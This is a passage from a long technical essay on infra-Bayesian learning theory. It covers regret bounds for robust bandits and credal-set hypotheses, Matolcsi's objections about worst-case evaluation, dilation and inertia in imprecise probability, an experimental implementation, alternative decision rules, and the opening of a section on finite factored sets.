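For ordinary hypotheses, Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to measure how hard a class is to learn. Suppose the learner's current estimate of the environment is M̄, and it draws its next action from a distribution p. Some hypotheses predict almost the same outcomes as M̄ for the actions that p is likely to produce, so the next observation will hardly help to rule them out. The learner should therefore choose p to lose little reward if one of them is true. In one version, the coefficient is

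min over p of max over M of [best value under M − expected value of p under M],

where M ranges over the hypotheses whose squared distance from M̄, averaged over the actions in p, is at most ε². The distance is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Appel and Kosoy adapt this to credal sets by making the distance asymmetric. The distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ is

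max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

which is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, if the learner estimates that red has probability 0.5 and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero. An adversary that obeys the hypothesis could produce exactly what the learner expects.

They also calculate the loss from the reward that the learner expects under M̄, because the adversary may not be choosing the worst outcome for the learner. They make the cutoff at ε² gradual, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight. With the sharp cutoff, they could not prove a guarantee for hypotheses just beyond it.

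The learner also needs a way to estimate rewards, and it is no longer enough for its estimates to be consistent with the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A learner that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward every time. Appel and Kosoy's estimator, partly inspired by logical induction, works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside what the hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error.

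The regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for the estimation error. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, this gives a regret of about √T. If it shrinks only as √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about √T, so the theory does not determine the exact rate. It does determine which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. A class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. It is unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

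### Hypotheses that allow several labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction with sets of possible labels instead of sets of distributions. In each round, the learner sees an instance, predicts a set of labels and then sees the actual label. The true hypothesis assigns each instance a set of allowed labels, and a prediction is correct if it contains the actual label and only allowed labels. The learner is overconfident if it leaves out the actual label and underconfident if it includes a label that isn't allowed. For example, a learner may have to predict the next character in a Python file. If the file starts with "2=", the next character must be another "=", but many characters can follow "2==".

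Kosoy proved that, with finitely many labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes in N rounds must stay below a constant, grow as √N up to logarithmic factors, or equal N. In classical online learning, only the first and last cases occur.

Her example of the middle case has the labels 0 and 1. One unknown number k always gets the label 1, while every other number may get either. If the learner predicts {0, 1} for k, it makes an underconfidence mistake each time and cannot tell from the labels it sees. If it predicts {1} for another number, it risks an overconfidence mistake, but a 0 then shows that this number is not k. The learner can predict {0, 1} for the first m appearances of each number and then switch to {1} if it has seen only 1s for that number. It makes at most m mistakes on k and at most one on each other number that appears more than m times. Over N rounds, the total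 is at most m + N/m. With 10,000 rounds and m = 100, that is at most 200 mistakes, and Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

The same three rates appear in an older problem, apple tasting, where the learner finds out the true label only after predicting 1. Kosoy explains this match by translating every apple tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes. Her theory assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, and she reports that early attempts to drop this assumption with classical methods failed.

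### A learner that runs in polynomial time

The regret bounds for robust bandits so far did not limit how long the learner may take to compute its next choice. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of these problems for which a learner achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description.

In their class, the arms form a ball and so do the outcomes. The reward is the sum of a linear function of the arm and a linear function of the outcome. A hypothesis consists of two matrices and a vector, B, C and d. It allows every distribution whose mean outcome y satisfies

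Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The hypotheses must also satisfy a transversality condition, which keeps the solutions of these equations from being nearly tangent to the outcome ball. Let D be the ball and K(x) the set of solutions inside it. There must be a number S between 0 and 1 such that, for every arm x and every solution p outside D,

distance from p to D ≥ S × distance from p to K(x).

Suppose D is a disk of radius 1 and the solutions form a horizontal line at height c. K(x) is then a chord of half-length √(1 − c²), which is also the largest S that works. It is 0.8 for c = 0.6 but only 0.14 for c = 0.99. If the reward is the horizontal coordinate, the worst case is at the left end of the chord. A learner that estimates the height as 0.609 when it is 0.6 gets the worst case wrong by 0.007. If it estimates 0.999 when the height is 0.99, an error of the same size, it gets the worst case wrong by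 0.096. The learner therefore needs much more precise estimates when the line is nearly tangent to the disk.

Kosoy and Pathak first give a simpler algorithm with a regret of order T^(2/3). They rescale both balls to radius 1 and combine an arm and an outcome into the vector w = (1, x, y). The equations hold exactly if w lies in a certain subspace, which the learner does not know. It keeps an ellipsoid as its current picture of this subspace and plays in blocks of n rounds:

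1. For each arm, it collects the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. These are its guesses for the possible mean outcomes.
2. If some arm has no guesses, it plays that arm for the whole block. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its guesses.
3. After the block, it averages the n outcomes. If the average and the arm give a vector outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include this vector.

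With n = 100, the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.1, which contains no vector of the form (1, x, y), so the learner has no guesses for any arm. If the first average gives a vector of length 1.2, the ball becomes a thin ellipsoid that reaches 1.204 in that direction and still only 0.1 in the others. The learner is optimistic because it considers only outcomes like those it has seen, within the margin of error. It may never discover everything the adversary could do, but outcomes the adversary never uses do no harm.

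A block that stretches the ellipsoid may lose up to n times the range of rewards, but the number of such blocks grows only with the logarithm of n. In each of the remaining full blocks, the average reward is within about 1/√n of V*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret on the order of 10,000.

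The faster learner doesn't wait for a fixed number of rounds if the outcomes already contradict its picture. Let V be the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, and let p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, which exceeds 1 exactly when w lies outside. Instead of excluding such outcomes, the learner gives each arm the score

min over y in D of [r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y)]

and plays the arm with the highest score. After k rounds with average outcome ȳ, it ends the block once k·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1. A large discrepancy ends the block after a few rounds, while a small one lets it continue. Each block costs about λ however long it is, the number of blocks is of order log T, and the learner's optimism costs about 1/λ per round. Setting λ to about √T gives a total of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds on the same rough scale. According to Kosoy and Pathak, GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes on the slower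 algorithm.

No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case with the same lower bound. The constant in the upper bound contains a term proportional to (1 + 1/S)², which is 4 for S = 1 and 121 for S = 0.1.

Choosing the arm still looks hard, because the learner must maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximization. This problem is not convex, but it has a quadratic objective and only six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time, and Kosoy and Pathak prove that the approximation does not change the rate of regret.

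### Small changes that make learning intractable

Learning is NP-hard for several modest extensions of this class, so an efficient learner for any of them would give efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. This makes learning hard too, because one could find the best arm by running an efficient learner against simulated worst-case outcomes and taking the arm it chose in a randomly selected round.

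One extension lets the arms form a cube. The reduction starts from the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An arm gives each point a number between −1 and 1. For each link, the hypothesis sets one coordinate of the mean outcome to a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at the link's two ends. The reward is one further coordinate, s, which the adversary makes as low as the unit ball permits. The larger the other coordinates are, the less the adversary can lower s, so the best arm maximizes the sum of the squared differences. The maximum occurs at a corner of the cube, where each point's number is 1 or −1 and the sum is four times the number of links between the groups. If the arms form a ball instead, maximizing the same sum is a standard eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

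Learning is also hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A point in a simplex can represent a probability distribution over finitely many possibilities, so this case includes linear constraints on such a distribution, which are probably the most natural use of credal sets. A simplex of arms, however, causes no difficulty if the outcomes form a ball, because the learner can restrict itself to the corners of the simplex and run Exp3.

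Another hard extension lets the matrix C depend linearly on the arm. The equations can then force some outcome coordinates to equal products of three arm coordinates. Maximizing such products can encode the search for a clique, a group of points in a network all linked to one another. These hypotheses still belong to the class in Kosoy's thesis, so a learner for that whole class can achieve regret of order √T but, under standard assumptions about computation, cannot do so in polynomial time.

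Learning can be computationally hard even when the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each hypothesis and each arm is a group of k points. If the hypothesis is the group U, the best arm is U, and the outcome is a network in which the points of U form a clique. The reward is the share of pairs in the chosen group that are linked. Suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round. The learner sees the whole network after one round and has nothing more to observe, but low regret requires it to find a clique of size k, which is NP-hard.

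The traffic example lies outside the tractable class because its arms and outcomes form boxes and its reward multiplies trips by waiting times. Setting the lights may still be easy if the problem is small or has more structure. But the efficient learner solves a much narrower problem than the one that motivated the theory.

### Environments with lasting state

In a bandit, the learner's choice in one round does not change what it can guarantee in the next, but an agent in the world can make lasting changes, including irreversible mistakes. The infra-Bayesian definition of learnability, which Gelb has also explained, accounts for such changes. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Regret is the best guaranteed discounted reward under the hypothesis minus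 the discounted reward the policy guarantees, with rewards scaled so that the best possible total is 1.

If a class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that follows the best policy for a prior over the class will learn. A mixture averages the values of its hypotheses, so the average regret of this policy cannot be higher than that of the learning policies. Its regret on every hypothesis with positive weight must therefore also go to zero. But many classes are not learnable. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0, and the agent can never go back. Whichever door it takes, it has a regret of 1 under one of the two hypotheses. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem.

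Returning the agent to the starting state after a fixed number of steps avoids this problem. Appel and Kosoy study episodic robust Markov decision processes in which the learner does not know the credal sets in advance. They treat a policy for a whole episode as one arm and the sequence of states, actions and rewards as its outcome. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they obtain a regret of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors.

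In 2020, Yi Tian and co-authors obtained a bound of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for games in which the learner cannot see its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy read this as a result about robust Markov decision processes, since an opponent who influences the next state is equivalent to an adversary who picks from a credal set. Both results use as their benchmark the value the learner could guarantee if it knew the game. Tian and co-authors showed that the best policy in hindsight is a poor benchmark here, because regret against it can grow exponentially with episode length.

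One factor of H in the older bound comes from scaling the rewards differently. After correcting for this, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The advantage is thus mainly theoretical, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a regret of order √T without seeing the opponent's actions. The theorems provide no rate for an agent that faces a single sequence of events without resets.

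### What credal sets made possible and what they left out

Because the hypotheses are credal sets, Kosoy and her coauthors could reuse confidence ellipsoids, the minimax theorem and the decision-estimation coefficient. Their results can also be compared directly with older ones. A stochastic linear bandit is a robust bandit whose credal sets fix the mean reward, and the regret rate is √T for both, although the more general setting introduces new geometric constants.

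These algorithms do not use the infra-Bayesian update, because the benchmark adds up a separate guarantee for each round and the learner commits to a complete policy at the start of each episode. The theorems therefore do not depend on a-measures or show that a-measures help an agent learn.

Some problems with predictors fit the framework. If the arms are "one box" and "both boxes", and the predictor reliably foresees each round's choice, the credal set for "one box" contains only the outcome with $1,000,000. The learner can discover this by trying both arms, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. A predictor that responds to what the agent will do in later rounds does not fit, because the credal set for a round depends only on that round's arm. These theorems do not cover physicalist hypotheses.

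## What worst-case evaluation costs

The theorems on robust bandits establish the best available guarantee for a learner, but that guarantee may be of little use when the environment is not adversarial. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.4 or an option whose expected reward lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1. The maximin rule picks the certain 0.4. If the other option's true expectation is 0.9, the agent gives up 0.5 on average every time it chooses. The rule also can't guide the choice if the credal set is so broad that it contains a distribution under which every option yields 0, because all options then have the same worst case.

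One early reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts pointed out that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he did not choose his plans based on that worst case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and applies the maximin rule only within each one. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. It therefore assumes the worst only about what it can never learn. She added that averaging over possible worlds also requires an assumption. A Bayesian whose prior covers only simple worlds that are easy to compute assumes that the real world is one of them, which she thinks is false. Infra-Bayesianism assumes only that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

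This is a good reply if the agent's hypotheses capture most of what is favorable about its environment. Otherwise, a learner can have low regret and still behave badly.

### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

David Matolcsi, who also raised the monotonicity objection, spent about three months studying the theory with Kosoy. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he asked how well classical and infra-Bayesian learners do in environments that their hypotheses don't describe.

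His first example is a classical learner whose actions do not affect what it observes. There are two possible observations, and one of the learner's two actions always incurs 0.1 more loss than the other. Under all of its hypotheses, each action produces the observations with fixed probabilities. The learner could take the worse action for as long as the observations strictly alternate, then switch permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. If the observations are coin flips, the pattern lasts about two rounds on average, so the policy has very low regret. But if the observations always alternate, the learner takes the worse action forever.

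Adding a hypothesis that predicts alternation leaves the same problem for other patterns. Matolcsi uses the square-free numbers, those not divisible by any square greater than 1. If one observation appears in exactly the rounds whose numbers are square-free, no model with finitely many states predicts the sequence.

Infra-Bayesian learners can have the same defect. Suppose, as Kosoy did in a reply, that one observation is bad and brings a loss of 1, while the other brings no loss. If the hypothesis is that anything can happen, Murphy, the imagined opponent, can show the bad observation every round, so the best guaranteed loss is 1 per round. The policy with the defect guarantees this too. Murphy can exploit the defect only by alternating the observations, which brings an average loss of 0.5 per round, and the defect adds only 0.1. The policy therefore has no regret by the robust benchmark.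 But in a harmless world that happens to alternate, it loses 0.6 per round when it could have lost 0.5.

The infra-Bayesian learner does better with the square-free sequence, where the bad observation appears in about 60.8 percent of rounds. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that every fourth and every ninth observation is good, and the rest can be anything. Murphy can then show the bad observation in two thirds of rounds, for a loss of 0.667 per round. If the learner took the costly action whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy could show that pattern instead and raise the loss to 0.608 + 0.1 = 0.708. This defect would therefore produce regret under the hypothesis, so a learner with low regret cannot have it, even if the learner knows nothing about square-free numbers.

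A rough hypothesis protects a learner that cannot fully describe its environment. Matolcsi regards this as an improvement over classical theory, and it is the clearest case for infra-Bayesianism in his article. But he doesn't know which collection of rough hypotheses would be enough for realistic environments and still small enough for an agent to use.

He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which together are worth more than avoiding a burn. Murphy would not have allowed so much good luck just to trick the agent into touching the stove, so none of the agent's hypotheses explains what has happened. Low regret on those hypotheses therefore no longer rules out touching the stove.

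Kosoy first replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored the stove, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it had learned. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone does not forbid touching the stove, but she expected natural algorithms to avoid it unless some plausible hypothesis recommended it. She looked for a stronger requirement that would rule it out, such as requiring the learner's policy to remain the best when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. But two hypotheses can both be true if one is a more specific version of the other, and there may be no policy that is best under both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because touching it could always help in some untested way. Even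 if she is right about exploration, her conclusion means that the existing guarantees do not protect what the agent has learned about the stove.

One proposed repair is to add hypotheses that events unrelated to the stove cause at most a certain average loss. Good luck would then be evidence for a lower average loss. Matolcsi objects that the average needs a time frame. If the time frame is a fixed number of rounds, longer and longer runs of good and bad observations can violate every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis changes with the discount factor, which the definition of learnability does not allow. For example, to test the hypothesis that a stove burns people for half their lives and then turns things to gold, an agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves.

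Even the best policy for a given prior can go wrong. Suppose the observations spell out in Morse code that the agent will get a long period of high reward if it keeps taking a low-reward action until a certain round. The reward does not come, and a new message says that this time the offer is genuine. With a contrived prior, a Bayesian or infra-Bayesian agent can keep believing such messages for a substantial part of its life. The infra-Bayesian agent reasons that if Murphy were free to choose the observations, he would show bad ones, so the message must come from a law that forces him to keep his promises.

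More natural priors may avoid this. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. It implies that if every other bit is 0, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts those zeros with near certainty, whatever the remaining bits are. Diffractor had used this pattern as an example of a hypothesis that calls for a set of distributions, but a Bayesian can learn it without one. However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the theorem concerns prediction rather than action. Matolcsi also reported that it was still unknown whether a similar result holds when every other bit is 0 only with some fixed probability.

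In a less technical review published around the same time, Matolcsi credited infra-Bayesianism with handling Newcomb-like problems well. His main complaint was that it had many definitions but very few theorems showing that its agents have a desirable property that classical agents lack. He also noted that it did not deal with irreversible mistakes or the difficulty of finding a prior that is both broad and computable. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that such a prior exists, since simple deep learning algorithms already learn in many different domains. The regret bounds published since 2024 partly address the complaint about theorems, but they cover only bandits and problems that restart after each episode.

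Matolcsi also doubted that dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal agent for the theory to help. He compared expecting it to help to expecting Napoleon's teacher to raise him better by studying the mathematics of optimization. This doubt applies to any theory of ideal agents.

### Dilation and inertia

Imprecise probability had already faced two objections about learning. One is dilation, where learning a fact widens the range of an agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Roger White. Paint hides which side of a fair coin is heads. Someone writes a proposition X on one side and not-X on the other, putting whichever is true on heads. The coin lands with X showing.

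Suppose the agent's probability for X ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and let x be any value in that range. Before the toss, heads has probability exactly 0.5. If X is showing after the toss, the coin landed heads exactly when X is true, so the probability of heads is now x. If not-X is showing, it is 1 − x. In both cases, the range for heads widens to 0.1–0.9.

White argues that if an agent knows its belief will widen whatever it sees, it should already have the wider belief. The usual answer is that the two possible results of the toss lead to different sets of distributions, even though both sets give heads the same range of probabilities. A distribution that gives heads a high probability after one result gives it a low probability after the other, and the two probabilities always average 0.5.

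Dilation can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose that after seeing the coin, the agent can choose between a bet that pays $100 on heads and a certain $30. If it conditions each distribution, the bet's worst-case expected payoff is $10, so the agent takes the $30 whichever side is showing. But always betting would have guaranteed an expected payoff of $50.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal. If the agent planned to bet in both cases and sees X, betting is worth 50x + 50(1 − x) = $50 under every distribution. Taking the $30 is worth 15 + 50(1 − x), which could be as little as $20, so the agent bets. The oddity remains, because the bet's value after renormalization still depends on the case that did not occur. The bet is worth $90 if the agent would also have bet on heads in the other case, and $10 if the other case would have paid nothing.

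The second objection is inertia, meaning that evidence never narrows a credal set that is wide enough. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent sees three heads in a row. This result is 729 times as likely with the 0.9 bias. If the prior probability of that bias ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, conditioning raises the lower end to 0.88. But if the prior ranges from 0 to 1, the posterior does too, because every probability in that range is the posterior for some prior. A prior of 1/730, for example, becomes one half.

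The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Walley was not troubled by the inability to learn from complete ignorance, because he considered it a trivial state and thought an agent whose credal set is merely close to it can learn. Susanna Rinard concludes instead that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another suggestion is to discard distributions that gave the evidence an extremely small probability.

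A prior over credal sets avoids inertia if the possibilities the agent wants to tell apart are separate hypotheses. If each of the two biases is a hypothesis with weight one half, three heads change the odds to 729 to 1. But the agent must then choose exact weights, which imprecise probability was meant to make unnecessary.

If both biases belong to the same credal set, whether the infra-Bayesian update overcomes the inertia depends on the reward the agent would have received on the other branches. A bet that pays 1 if the next flip is heads has a worst-case value of 0.1 at first. After three heads, the bet is still worth 0.1 if the reward on the other branches was 0, but it is worth 0.9 if that reward was 1, the maximum.

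Broad hypotheses can even gain weight. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and to the hypothesis that anything can happen. If the other branches would have paid 1, seeing three heads multiplies the first weight by 0.729 and the second by 1, so the broad hypothesis ends up with more weight. The choice between betting on heads and betting on tails still depends only on the first hypothesis, because both bets have a worst case of 0 under the broad one.

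### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on simple repeated choices. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, picks the best policy, samples an action from it, and updates its a-measures on what it observes. When they gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent, the two agents behaved identically in four bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

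The next experiment had two arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of getting 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second. The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bayesian does worse. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards, whereas Exp3 would eventually switch.

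The experiment's version of Newcomb's problem uses prizes of $1 and $10. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box is worth 10α dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better if α is above 0.55. The agent made the right choice on both sides of this threshold. But it was given the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had to plan but had nothing to learn. The experiment therefore does not test Kosoy's 2023 claim that an infra-Bayesian learner would succeed in repeated Newcomb-like games in which classical reinforcement learning fails.

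The agent does learn in the third experiment, the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 if the world is risky, but not if it is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The greedy Bayesian agents always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn if the true world were known.

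| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 percent | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 percent | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1 percent | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1 percent | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A second kind of Bayesian agent explores by Thompson sampling, which means it acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. It did little better with the wrong prior, and its median regret was 595.2.

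The figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1 percent chance of going off at each pull. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior about 63 times. In the safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It learned which arm gave higher rewards and then avoided that arm.

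This caution gives better results on average if more than 4 percent of worlds are risky. For a Bayesian who knows which arm is better and gives a risky world probability q, that arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10q and the other has 0.3. The Bayesian will therefore also avoid the better arm if q is above 0.04. Even a Bayesian who considered safe and risky worlds equally likely should do about as well in the risky worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent. The large difference in the table depends on the Bayesian having a prior q below 0.04 when nearly every world is risky. The experiment does show an advantage of not having to choose q, but the infra-Bayesian agent does worse in safe worlds.

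Aryal and colleagues note that the program handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems without lasting state, and that its regret still grows linearly.

### Other rules for the same beliefs

An agent with a credal set can use rules other than maximin. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one under each distribution and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, with more weight on the worst for a more pessimistic agent. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution. The table applies these rules to the choice at the start of this section and to a single pull in the trap bandit by an agent that knows which arm is better.

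| Rule | Certain 0.4, or between 0.3 and 1 | Worse arm, or better arm with a possible trap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Certain 0.4 | Worse arm |
| Minimax regret | Uncertain option (largest shortfall 0.1, against 0.6) | Worse arm (0.4, against 9.6) |
| Hurwicz | Uncertain option if the weight on the worst case is below 6/7 | Better arm if that weight is below 0.04 |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |

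Minimax regret takes the promising gamble here and avoids the trap, but its choice can depend on options that the agent does not take. Suppose a third option pays 1 when the uncertain option is at its worst and 0 when it is at its best. The agent will not choose the third option, because its largest shortfall is 1. But adding it raises the uncertain option's largest shortfall to 0.7 while the certain option's stays at 0.6, so the agent switches to the certain 0.4.

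E-admissibility can give poor results if an agent applies it one step at a time. In an example by Adam Elga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees 5. Refusing the first bet is best if heads has a probability above 0.6, and refusing the second is best if it is below 0.4, so the rule permits each refusal, even though no single probability makes refusing both the best plan. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that one can. A maximin agent that compares whole plans accepts both bets.

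The raw infra-Bayesian update preserves the total expected reward of each plan under each distribution. An agent can therefore replace worst-case evaluation with any decision rule that uses only these totals and still remain consistent with its original plan. In the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, a Hurwicz agent that puts a weight of 0.4 on the worst case values matching the coin at 0.7 and always saying "tails" at 0.65. After heads, the raw update gives the same two values, so the agent still matches the coin. Minimax regret would also require storing the value of the best plan under each distribution.

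The definition of an infradistribution does not work for a Hurwicz agent, because upper completion adds points with arbitrarily large constants, which would make the best case infinite for every option. The agent would have to use the set as it was before completion. The duality theorem would also fail, because the Hurwicz value is not generally a concave function of the payoff.

The learning theorems depend even more heavily on maximin. Suppose the only arm has an expected reward between 0.3 and 1. With equal weights on the best and worst cases, its Hurwicz value is 0.65, but an adversary can hold the reward at 0.3 forever. No learner can reduce its average shortfall below 0.35, so a regret bound with this benchmark is impossible. E-admissibility provides no single value to use as a benchmark. For minimax regret, the closest benchmark is the best arm in hindsight. Using it brings back the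 regularity conditions that robust bandits avoid when there are infinitely many arms.

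## Finite factored sets and their independence theorem

Infra-Bayesianism changes how an agent weighs possible worlds but not how it divides them into variables, which is the subject of finite factored sets. Garrabrant objected that causal graphs work badly when some variables are functions of others. In the simplest case, one variable is an exact copy of another.

### A copy that no graph can represent

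Let X be the position of a switch that is on with probability 0.6, let Y be a record of that position that is never wrong, and let W be the state of a lamp that is on with probability 0.9 when the switch is on and 0.1 when it is off. Y determines X, so W is independent of X given Y. X also determines Y, so W is independent of Y given X. But W depends on both X and Y, because the lamp is more likely to be on when the switch is on.

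No causal graph on X, Y and W satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness, which together require its d-separations to match the independences in the data:

1. If a link joins two variables, nothing d-separates them, because the link is a path with no middle variable to block.
2. W is independent of X given Y. By faithfulness, Y d-separates W from X, so no link joins W and X.
3. W is independent of Y given X. By faithfulness, X d-separates W from Y, so no link joins W and Y.
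4. W therefore has no links at all, and no path connects it to X. By the Markov condition, W is independent of X, which is false.

If we give up faithfulness, several graphs fit the distribution. In Y ← X → W, the lamp responds to the switch, and in X → Y → W, it responds to the record. Each graph fails to imply one of the two conditional independences, and no amount of data can favor either graph, since X and Y always have the same value. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that it makes no sense to ask which of two copies a third variable "looks at", because there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content. He considered this the biggest philosophical difference between his framework and Pearl's.

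A defender of graphs can answer that the question does make sense if someone can alter the record without touching the switch and see whether the lamp changes. But then the set of possible worlds should include worlds where the record is wrong, so X and Y are no longer copies.

One can always delete an exact copy from the list of variables, but other functions are harder to do without. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a function of the energies of its particles, and a physicist may want to reason about both. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show that the same failure occurs with a list of measurements, their mean, and a later variable that depends on the mean with some noise. D-separation, with a capital D, extends d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are functions of their parents, but they report that it does not cover this case either.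 Deleting variables also doesn't help Garrabrant, who wants to treat every partition of the set of possible worlds as a variable. For two coin tosses, all 15 partitions are functions of the finest one.

### Writing a set as a product

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces the graph with a way of writing the set of possible worlds as a product. A factorization of a set is a set of nontrivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one element. This arranges the set in a grid with one axis for each factor. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

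The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. Each factor corresponds to a question about an unknown element:

- {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}} alone: "Which number is it?"
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}: "Is it below 2?" and "Is it even?"
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}: "Is it below 2?" and "Is it 0 or 3?"
- {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} and {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}: "Is it even?" and "Is it 0 or 3?"

The three yes-or-no questions together do not form a factorization, because no number is below 2, even, and neither 0 nor 3. "Is it 0?" and "Is it even?" do not form one either, because no number is both 0 and odd.

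The size of a set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, which has a single factor. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations. One has a single factor, and the other 60 arrange the elements in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are 720 ways to fill such a grid, but swapping the rows or reordering the columns leaves the factorization unchanged, so each factorization appears 12 times. Eight elements have 1,681 factorizations, and 16 have about 182 billion. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not contain these numbers, and he added them in April 2021.

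Factors must be independent of one another, so two variables in a causal graph cannot both be factors if one influences the other. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant described factors as independent sources of randomness. If a lamp depends partly on a switch, one factor determines the switch's position and another supplies the additional randomness in the lamp.

### Histories and time order

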